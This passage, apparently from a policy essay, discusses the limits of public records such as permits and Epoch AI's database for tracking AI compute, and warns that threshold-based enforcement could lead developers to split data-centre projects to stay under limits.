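One argument against relying on public records is that they can appear too late. Mississippi's full list of xAI's Southaven turbines appeared a year after the first delivery, and in a year one Abilene building could do enough computing to pass California's threshold 27 times. Records are also incomplete. Epoch AI's database, which draws on much more than permits, may cover as little as 30% of the world's AI compute. A regulator that looked only at known sites would therefore learn most about the companies that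 were already easiest to observe.

Using the records for enforcement could also make them less useful. Developers already have commercial reasons to file under obscure names or keep sites below permit thresholds. If a regulator began to investigate every AI site above 50 megawatts, they would have a legal reason too, and some would split their projects into 49-megawatt sites. Many data centres in Texas already have estimated emissions just below the level at which the public would have a say, which suggests that developers plan around thresholds.
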